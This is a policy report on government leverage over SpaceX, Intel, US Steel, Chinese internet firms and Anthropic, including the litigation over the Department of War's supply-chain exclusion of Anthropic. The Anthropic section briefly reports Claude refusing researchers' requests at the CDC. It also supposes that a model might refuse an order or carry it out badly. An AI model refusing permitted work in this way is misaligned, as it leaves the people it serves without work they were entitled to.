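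Some officials supported him anonymously. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two American officials and one Western official who said that Pentagon leaders had received a message that the service needed to be slowed. At the time, Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries.

Other sources blamed Musk. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* reports that he made the decision after several conversations with administration officials. The Telegraph's sources said Musk had suggested the restrictions and Trump had agreed. These accounts may be compatible, since Musk could have proposed the restrictions and someone in the White House could have approved them and told the Pentagon.

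The administration publicly denied responsibility. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had given no such instructions and that SpaceX could make such decisions under its terms of service. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government did not control how a private company let people use its product. Both had good reason to avoid blame for weakening Ukraine's air defences. Either the White House gave the order, and the government had more control over Starshield than its secretaries admitted, or SpaceX changed a military service in the middle of a war without its customer's instructions.

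Trump said on 19 October that he did not know who was responsible but would like to find out. Two days later he reportedly ordered Musk to lift the restrictions. Ukrainian officials told the Kyiv Independent on 23 October that terminals were still losing their connection at 161 kilometres an hour. According to the senators' letter, the restrictions ended on 24 October. On 12 November President Zelensky reported new restrictions, and SpaceX denied making any changes.

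The contract might settle who had the right to impose the limits, but neither side had published its terms. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to Musk on 20 November that the use of the commercial satellites did not entitle SpaceX to change the service unilaterally, and asked who had ordered the changes. More than a week later, he complained that he still could not get the company to pick up the phone, according to UA.News' *Congressman Himes called on SpaceX to provide an explanation*.

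Himes, who was due to become the committee's chairman in January 2027, threatened to oppose funding for government systems that SpaceX was developing. *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026) explains that Congress could "ring-fence" the money by withholding it until the company met certain conditions. This would do less immediate harm than cancelling launches, because the military does not yet depend on the unfinished systems. But it would delay them, and Himes might not have the votes. Musk had written earlier that month that he was "happy to cancel" any contracts the government did not want.

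### The end of Falcon 9

SpaceX made nearly 94 per cent of American orbital launches in 2025 and about 90 per cent in 2026 up to November, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Politico put the 2025 share at 85 per cent, perhaps because it counted launches differently. In 2025 SpaceX also launched 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national security programme and all five American cargo and crew flights to the space station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026).

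SpaceX now wants to stop flying Falcon 9, the rocket behind these figures. *A New Era for Space Launch* (Dominik, 2026) reports that the company no longer accepts Falcon 9 bookings beyond the end of 2028. Musk wants to move engineers to Starship, a much larger rocket that he needs for new Starlink satellites and for data centres in space. By late October, Starship had flown 14 times and had put payloads into orbit once. Politico reports that many military satellites do not fit Starship's design (quoted in Political Wire, *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket*, 2026).

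The Space Force tried to book launches for three future missions, but SpaceX turned it down and no other company offered to fly them. The details come from *Ракета Falcon 9 уходит, а замены нет* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Politico report, which also describes the state of SpaceX's rivals:

- United Launch Alliance's Vulcan has had trouble with its boosters, and the military has moved some of its missions to Falcon 9.
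- Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded in May 2026 and wrecked the company's only launch pad in Florida. It will not fly again until 2027.
- Rocket Lab, Stoke Space and Relativity Space are developing medium-sized rockets but have not yet flown them successfully.

New companies cannot win these military contracts until they have shown that their rockets are reliable. Commercial customers can book earlier, so they may take the first available flights before the Space Force is allowed to buy any. In November the Pentagon offered Rocket Lab a conditional $150 million loan to help it grow.

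Starlink also has no ready substitute. The head of an industry association told Novelly that competitors such as Amazon Leo were a year or two from operating.

SpaceX could refuse new orders without breaking a promise, because it sold the government particular launches and never agreed to keep Falcon 9 flying. The government does not own the rocket's design, so it cannot hire another company to build the rocket. At the normal rate of use, NASA's newly ordered crew flights would last only through 2028, two years before the space station is due to retire.

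### SpaceX by the six tests

| Test | Launches and crew flights | Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Strong over individual missions, but SpaceX decides how long to keep its rockets. | Disputed. Musk and the administration each said the other could set limits. |
| Information | Good on the safety of crewed flights. | Poor. Congress could not find out who ordered the slowdown. |
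| Competence | Strong. NASA and the Space Force have engineers who can judge a rocket. | Technical skill was of little use without access to SpaceX's records. |
| Custody | The government holds its satellites. SpaceX holds the rockets and capsules. | Users hold the terminals. SpaceX runs the network. |
| Replaceability | Poor until rivals fly regularly. | Poor for at least a year or two. |
| Usable sanctions | Weak, since cancelling would stop the government's own missions. | Congress can withhold money for new systems, but had not done so by late November 2026. |

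### The case for leaving SpaceX alone

SpaceX's defenders can point to results that closely directed government programmes did not achieve. According to an anonymous online summary of SpaceX's share prospectus, NASA estimated that Falcon 9 cut the cost of launching a kilogram from a historical average of $18,500 to about $2,700. The lower figure assumes a full rocket at the advertised price, and military customers usually pay more, but no other American company has matched it. Much of the saving came from landing and reusing boosters, a technique SpaceX developed largely on its own initiative.

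SpaceX also ended a gap in American crew transport. After the last Shuttle flight in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russian spacecraft until the Dragon capsule first carried astronauts in 2020. NASA set the safety requirements and certified the capsule but let the company choose most of the design.

NASA gave Boeing a similar fixed-price contract in 2014, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. Boeing's Starliner had thruster problems on its first crewed test flight in 2024 and returned without its astronauts. The freedom that helped SpaceX was not enough for Boeing to succeed. Closer direction from NASA might have helped Boeing but might also have prevented some of SpaceX's better ideas, and NASA could not have known in 2014 which company needed it.

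The government still has legal power over SpaceX. SpaceXChart's *S-1 Summary* lists rules on launch licences, radio spectrum, international coordination and export controls among those that could each interrupt the company's operations. SpaceX also launches from government bases in Florida and California. But regulators can use most of these powers only to stop the company, and grounding Falcon 9 would also stop it from launching military satellites. The Defense Production Act could be more useful for putting government launches first, but it is less clear that the president could use it to make SpaceX keep building a rocket it wants to retire.

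## Government shareholdings: Intel, US Steel and China's one per cent stakes

Musk's extra votes would let him overrule the US government even if it owned a large part of SpaceX. In 2025 the government acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel and a golden share in US Steel. Chinese state bodies own about 1 per cent of some units of ByteDance, Alibaba and other internet companies. The Intel stake is by far the largest of these, but it gives its holder the fewest rights over the company's decisions.

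The size of a government's stake alone is a poor guide to its control of a company, because a contract can restrict how the government votes its shares or give it rights that ordinary shares lack.

### How the government got a tenth of Intel

By 2025 Intel had missed most of the AI boom and needed money for its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. The Biden administration had awarded it billions of dollars in grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, but Intel had received only $2.2 billion when President Trump returned to office, according to an opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026).

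On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan met him four days later and kept his job. On 18 August a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, called Intel's chief financial officer about a deal for 10 per cent of the company. According to court documents described by Stan (2026) in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, Shapiro warned him against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said he could not predict the consequences. He also told the company to think about how a friendly administration could help it, for example to win customers.

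Intel's board found the terms unattractive, according to its minutes, but approved the deal two days later. An Intel shareholder is suing the directors and the Commerce Department, alleging extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A federal court was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

Whatever the court decides, the government had bargaining power over Intel before it owned any shares, because it held money that Intel badly needed and could affect Intel's customers through tariffs. The British government had been in a similar position with Power Jets, whose factory it could take back.

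The legal basis is less secure. Taylor-Kale (2026), who ran industrial policy at the Pentagon until 2025, counts about 30 such deals in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* and welcomes the lawsuit as a check on them. The Commerce Department argues that the CHIPS Act lets it enter into whatever transactions are necessary. Intel warned investors that a court or another branch of government could find the deal unauthorised.

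### What the Intel shares allow

Under the terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to the US securities regulator, the government agreed to pay $8.87 billion that it had already awarded, in return for up to 433.3 million shares. That is $20.47 a share, while Intel's stock closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, according to Tom's Hardware. More than a third of the shares went into escrow, to be released as Intel receives payments for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for national security.

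The government got no seat on Intel's board. It must vote for the board's nominees and recommendations and against any other proposal, as far as the law allows. It can vote freely only on matters that would break the agreement, stop Intel from meeting its obligations under it, or seriously damage the company's relationship with the government. On everything else, shareholders who opposed Intel's management would have about a tenth of the votes already committed against them. Intel warned in its filing that the arrangement would reduce other shareholders' influence.

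The government's most useful right is probably its warrants, which let it buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 per cent, and they expire after five years. At the share price of $62.54 on 1 December 2026, they would have let the government buy $15 billion of shares for $4.8 billion. The other shareholders would bear the cost, so the board has a strong reason to keep the foundry. The deterrent would disappear if the share price fell below $20.

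In exchange, the government gave up much of the control it had under the 2024 grant agreement. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing of the deal, the Commerce Department dropped its project milestones, workforce requirements that went beyond the law, and its claim to a share of cash from successful projects. It kept the limits on using CHIPS money for dividends or buybacks and on expanding in certain foreign countries.

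Milestones had let officials withhold money until Intel built what it had promised. The government gave up that power in exchange for shares, which it agreed to vote mostly as the board wished. The shares also gave the government another claim on Intel's success, in place of the cash payments it had lost. Intel needed money quickly, and its executives later said that without this deal and investments from Nvidia and SoftBank, they would have had to cut capital spending sharply.

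### Influence after the deal

Officials have followed Intel closely since then. Tan visits the Commerce Department about once a month to discuss customers and progress, according to 龙 in *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. His chief financial officer briefs Bill Frauenhofer, the department's senior chip official, every quarter. Frauenhofer's staff track new manufacturing technology, and the department is urging Intel to expand a New Mexico plant that does advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit.

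This is more access than most 10 per cent shareholders get, but the disclosed voting terms don't provide for it. Intel has good reasons to keep talking to a department that can influence its customers.

In August 2025 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was in Washington seeking relief from a proposed 100 per cent tariff on imported chips. Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged him to have Intel make some of Apple's chips, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026), which relays the Journal's reporting. Nearly a year later Trump announced that Apple would do so. Nvidia and SpaceX have also signed deals with Intel, reportedly under similar pressure.

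The government's power over Apple came from tariffs, which no ordinary shareholder controls. Owning part of Intel gave the government a financial reason to use that power on Intel's behalf, but the government could not make Intel's plants work well. Intel's foundry business lost $10.4 billion over the four quarters before the report, and Apple was expected to keep buying most of its chips from the Taiwanese company TSMC.

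The government's Intel shares were worth $27.1 billion on 1 December 2026, down from a peak of $61.7 billion on 30 June. They were still worth much more than the government paid, but a higher share price gives officials no extra say in what Intel makes.

In November 2026 Trump persuaded another chip company, Nvidia, to change its chief executive without using a shareholder's vote. The board had removed Jensen Huang less than two weeks earlier, in a scandal that raised national security concerns, then reinstated him after pressure from Trump and Vice President Vance. Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes Trump as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* reports that Nvidia acknowledged receiving "input" from senior officials, who assured it that Huang's return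 posed no security risk. The directors may also have wanted him back for commercial reasons, since the shares rose more than 30 per cent that day.

### A single share in US Steel

Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel for nearly $15 billion in June 2025. Trump approved the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement and issue a golden share. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the share pays no dividends, has no ordinary votes and cannot be transferred. But it lets the government block:

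- cuts to the investment the companies promised;
- changes to US Steel's name or headquarters, or a move to another country;
- the transfer of production or jobs abroad;
- large purchases of competing American businesses;
- certain decisions to close or idle American plants or to buy supplies abroad.

Some of the vetoes expire. The protection for the Granite City plant in Illinois lasts through 2027, and a veto on cuts to basic pay lasts through 2030, according to Newsio (2025). S&P Global reported that the government can also appoint one independent director. The law firm Weil notes that the national security agreement is not public, so outsiders have had to rely on the company's charter and summary of the terms.

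The charter gives the vetoes to Trump by name while he is president, and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House told Spotlight PA (2025) that the power belonged to "whoever the president is", but the charter's wording does not support this. David McCall, the steelworkers' union president, complained that Trump had gained "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation".

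In an official letter, Trump delegated the vetoes to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed a director. AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U. S. Steel Golden Share* (2025) reported this in November, five months after the sale.

### Did Trump save Granite City?

Paoli's (2025) *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* cites a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Trump had used the golden share to stop US Steel from shutting down operations at Granite City. US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt, later denied that there had been a veto. In CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, he said the company had restarted a blast furnace at Granite City because demand had increased, but admitted that it would need approval to close a plant.

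When a reporter asked Lutnick in June 2026 whether the government had used its golden share in US Steel, he replied "a little bit", according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. He described the approach as "noses in, fingers out" and said officials were "just chatting" with the company about ways to grow instead of making cuts.

These accounts are easier to reconcile if the veto had an effect without being formally used. A company that expects a refusal may drop its plan before asking, or agree to an alternative by phone. Burritt also had strong reason to avoid embarrassing the president. But rising demand could have saved the plant anyway, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

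The golden share is better at preventing closures than at getting new plants built. For new plants, the government relies on the companies' promise to invest $10.8 billion by the end of 2028. Burritt said in Semafor's *US Steel CEO says Nippon deal is paying off* (2026) that the golden share had not changed the company's strategy, and that the fixed commitment gave him more certainty than he had when US Steel was a public company. But according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), the agreement complicated union contract talks for both US Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs.

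### China's special shares

Chinese officials call their small holdings special management shares. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund backed by China's internet regulator, bought 1 per cent of the main Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. The state-owned company named one of the subsidiary's three directors. Press reports said that this director had a say in strategy, senior appointments and content control. ByteDance has said that Chinese licensing rules required the stake and that it does not affect TikTok outside China. In January 2023 a state fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba media business.

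The state could discipline both groups before it bought these shares. In 2018 regulators closed a popular ByteDance joke app, and the company's founder apologised publicly and promised to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, in 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following year. A director with one vote in three has none of these powers, but can learn about a decision before the company carries it out and object while it is still easy to change.

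The Chinese state can also influence companies through Communist Party committees. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate party organisations, and party rules call for one in any company with at least three party members. In a private company, the committee can pass on official wishes and tell the party what is happening inside. Outsiders can rarely see how much it influences a particular decision.

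### Would seizure drive away China's AI researchers?

The best-known special shares are in media businesses. The Cairo Review describes a wider set of controls on AI developers, including model registration, security reviews, government purchasing and access to state-funded computing power. It calls this "state steering" and argues that Beijing has good reason not to go further. AI companies depend on researchers who could work elsewhere, and on the freedom to experiment. If the state took over a leading company, its best people might leave and the rest might spend more time reporting to officials. Chinese policy documents heavily emphasise attracting talent and reforming pay, which suggests that the government takes this risk seriously.

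A simpler explanation in the same article is that Beijing already has so many ways to control companies that it rarely needs to own them. Both explanations predict that Beijing will leave AI companies in private hands, so the lack of seizures cannot show which is right.

Travel restrictions are a better test because they affect researchers directly. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Beijing therefore seems willing to keep talent by making it harder to leave, as well as by offering good pay and freedom.

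That may encourage founders to leave earlier. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the sale complied with its rules on exports, technology transfer and foreign investment. Officials were using regulatory powers, rather than a shareholding, to claim a say over a company that had already moved abroad.

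The talent argument plausibly helps explain why Beijing has not taken over its AI companies, but not why it uses other measures that could also drive researchers away. The Cairo Review calls this danger "over-steering". It expects that even in a crisis Beijing would try tighter licences, compulsory access and control of computing power before formal seizure.

### The three kinds of stake by the six tests

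| Test | Intel | US Steel | Chinese special shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Weak. The government must usually vote with the board. | Strong over closures and other named decisions. | Strong, but mostly through regulators. |
| Information | Good access, though much of it comes through Intel's managers. | One director and officials who monitor the agreement. | A director, and party members inside the company. |
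| Competence | Commerce staff follow the technology but do not direct it. | Less important, since a plant closure is easy to recognise. | Regulators know content well. Their grasp of advanced AI is harder to judge. |
| Custody | Intel holds its plants and designs. | US Steel holds its plants. | The companies hold their products. |
| Replaceability | Poor, if the government wants an American maker of advanced chips. | Moderate. Other American companies make steel. | Fairly good. Many Chinese companies compete. |
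| Usable sanctions | The warrants protect the foundry, but most other penalties would reduce the value of the government's own shares. | Refusing consent costs the government little. | Fines, closures and licence decisions, all available without shares. |

### The 2026 proposals for AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50 per cent stake in the large AI companies and hold the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted to share the profits with the public, block decisions that could harm Americans and promote policies that would help them.

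If the shares carried ordinary votes, the government could block a shareholder resolution with half of them but would need another shareholder's support to pass one. Shareholders also do not usually vote on when to release an AI model or how a customer may use it. Managers make those decisions and answer to the board, so Sanders's second aim would depend heavily on how many directors the government could appoint and what those directors could veto.

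The Trump administration's discussions were mainly about money. The news outlet NOTUS reported that officials had held preliminary talks with AI executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, about companies voluntarily giving shares to the government. The returns could be spent on public purposes or paid directly to households. Altman had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. Trump described it as making the public "a partner with the companies" and thought it would make people like AI better.

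By July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). A stake of that size could pay a dividend without giving officials any say over the technology. But the government could later seek influence as well as income. Reuters noted in a column that nobody had settled how a government shareholder would use its influence, or whether it would increase its stake to gain more influence. Trump had already told Fortune that he "should have asked for more" of Intel.

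### Shareholder, customer and regulator

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the Sanders plan, warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He feared a "central government AI" that officials could use to watch people, rewrite history and enforce approved opinions. He also blamed AI executives for frightening the public with talk of job losses, and joked that he could almost support the plan as a "stupidity tax".

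The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that government stakes would lead companies to compete for political favour instead of customers. It cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who found that regulators responsible for an industry's performance tend to confuse the public interest with the interests of existing companies. Kahn later ran the board that controlled American airline routes and fares, decided that it could not be fixed and helped abolish it. R Street also sees the Granite City case as a warning that a government with a stake in an AI company could pressure it over its models' output.

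That comparison goes too far if the stake carries no veto. Trump's power at Granite City came from a specific right in the charter, and nobody has proposed a similar right over a chatbot's answers. But he influenced Nvidia's choice of chief executive without one. Refusing public shareholdings would not protect AI companies from political pressure, though it would remove one excuse for it.

The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss. The government buys AI systems, regulates the companies that make them and enforces competition law against them. If it also owned shares in those companies, its decisions would change the value of its investment. Suppose a new safety rule reduced the value of a $1 trillion company by 10 per cent. The government would lose $5 billion on a 5 per cent stake and $50 billion on a 50 per cent stake. The public might gain much more from the rule, but those gains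 would not appear in the fund's accounts.

To address this problem, Kalash, who supports a limited public stake, would put the shares in a separate fund, away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, and limit or suspend their voting rights. Companies would get no special treatment in government purchasing and no protection from competition or liability law. These measures would reduce the conflict but also remove most of the control that Sanders wants.

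Kalash suggests that the government obtain other protections by contract when it provides public money or computing power. Even without owning shares, the government could require a company to keep essential public services running if it got into financial trouble, for instance, or to deposit its safety documents with a third party.

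## Anthropic and the Department of War: who decides how a model is used

A government can try to control an AI company as its customer, without owning any of it. The Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025, tried this with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. In March 2026 the department excluded the company from its supply chain as a security risk. This removed a supplier the department no longer trusted, but did not give it a version of Claude without the two limits.

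### Claude on classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The National Law Review describes Anthropic as the first leading AI developer to put models on classified government networks. Al Jazeera reported that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

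The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These were only contract terms, and Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do. Once a model was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not alter it or switch it off, even during an operation, whereas SpaceX can slow a Starshield terminal remotely.

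### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

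Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. He objected to the use of Claude in autonomous weapons mainly because he thought it was not reliable enough. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

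According to WFMD, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who would have the final say than about any planned operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic had expected the department to call the company in real time if the department needed an exception. A commander could reasonably find that unacceptable.

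Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

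In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments like Hegseth's to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal determinations under two laws. The department's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

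The negotiations continued after Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in his memo. Two days later, on 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided what the act would have required of Anthropic. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that this depends on what the government demands. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but his analysis takes the government's arguments seriously.

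The simplest demand the government can make under the act is for faster delivery of an existing product. Agencies regularly use this priority power, including for software. Using it here would have put the department first in line for Claude, but on Anthropic's usual terms, so it would not have settled the dispute.

The department was probably demanding the same model on different terms. The act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for national defence. The government could say that Claude is the same product with or without a usage policy, because the model weights do not change. Anthropic could reply that it sells Claude to nobody without these limits, so the government would be demanding a new product. The regulations let a company reject a priority order from a buyer that won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department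 directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad language arguably favours the government here, but presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War and few courts have tested it.

A demand to retrain Claude would be the most far-reaching, because engineers would have to change the model itself. The government could point out that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But the act does not clearly allow the president to order a product that a company doesn't make, and the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. In 2016 a magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. That case involved a weaker law, but it suggests that judges might resist an order to build something that defeats a company's own safeguards. Anthropic could also argue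 that the First Amendment protects its training choices as speech, a question courts have not settled.

An order to retrain would also be hard to enforce. Anthropic's own engineers would do the work, and officials would have to rely on tests to learn whether the restrictions were gone and whether anything else had got worse.

Rozenshtein noted that a threat can work even if its legal basis is doubtful, since a company may give in rather than risk criminal penalties. This threat did not work, and it was hard to reconcile with Hegseth's other threat, since it implied that Anthropic's technology was essential to national defence while the other implied that it was too dangerous to use.

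### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The laws' definitions of a supply chain risk differ by a few words, and the outcome depended largely on that difference.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | the same, but with "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" at the end |
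| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that § 3252 covers covert attacks, and that a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms is not a saboteur, even if officials find it arrogant. The department had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but it produced no evidence that the company could do so and stopped relying on the claim. It then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model. Lin answered that the department tests each model before using it and decides when to install a new one.

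She also found serious faults in how the department had reached its decision. The only explanation was Michael's four-page memo, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written it. The record contained no discussion of less drastic measures, although Congress had required the department to consider them.

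Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

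### Why training counted as manipulation

The D.C. Circuit judges had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April they refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military AI purchases during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

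In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that § 4713 does not require a bad motive. Anthropic's training can stop Claude from doing certain tasks, and Katsas considered that enough to "manipulate" the design and operation of a product the department relied on. He read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, it does not matter whether Anthropic restricted Claude to harm the military or because it honestly thought the model was unsafe for the job. It also did not matter that Anthropic could not access the model after delivery, because the training had already taken place.

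The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' requests at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California record appears to weaken both points. In that record, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In what seems to be the same dispute over the operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude, but the company did nothing to stop it and Amodei told the department that he had no objection.

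Katsas and Rao accepted Hegseth's wish for a "clean break", because reviewing each use of Claude separately would have been slow and uncertain. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that they treated the department's failure to follow the law's notice procedures as harmless. They also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department kept buying from it.

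The two courts' views on retaliation conflict less than they appear to, because Lin reviewed more of the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the department's supply chain, which Anthropic's refusal to accept the department's terms could explain. Lin also considered Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempted boycott. It is much harder to see why a disagreement over military use would require the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude.

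Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious acts, so it should cover only similar hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that a broader reading would let the government label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith.

The National Law Review says that, under the majority's reading, a software company might also count as a risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying or send out updates. The reading is broader still for AI, because nearly every commercial model is trained to refuse some requests. The department could therefore exclude almost any AI supplier under § 4713 if it could persuade a court that the risk to national security was reasonable.

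On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). By late November the court had not announced a decision, and the two sides had not announced a settlement. Lin's injunction still blocked the broader measures, but the exclusion under § 4713 remained in force.

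### When the limits are inside the product

The Air Force has F-35s but lacks the source code it would need to maintain their software. A government could have a complete working copy of an AI model and still not be sure what the model would do.

Anthropic's two prohibitions were in the contract, so the department could have ignored them by breaking its agreement. Training can also limit what a model does, because a developer adjusts the model's weights so that it tends to help with some requests and refuse others. These limits are part of the model, so an official cannot remove them by cancelling a clause or giving an order. According to the California court, models can also reflect mistaken judgements in their training data and behave in ways their developers did not intend.

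The department protects itself mainly by testing. With its cloud suppliers, it gives each new Claude model prompts that imitate real tasks and compares the answers with those of earlier models and people. This should catch a model that refuses a common request. It is less likely to reveal how the model will behave in a situation nobody thought to test, which is the reasonable part of Michael's concern. A customer with the weights and the right to change them could also retrain the model, but it would need skilled staff and would have to test the result.

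Excluding Anthropic does not remove this problem. Government lawyers conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A rival may agree in its contract to every lawful use and still deliver a model that refuses an order or carries it out badly. The department could complain under the contract, but perhaps only after the operation was over.

### A vendor's veto or a supplier's right to refuse

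The department's best argument is democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, and Congress and the courts can restrain him, whereas Amodei is unelected. If the law permits a military action, the commander should not need a company's permission, particularly when lives depend on a quick answer. Different suppliers could also set different limits, and officers would have to remember which model they could use for each task. A company that thinks the surveillance laws are out of date can ask Congress to change them.

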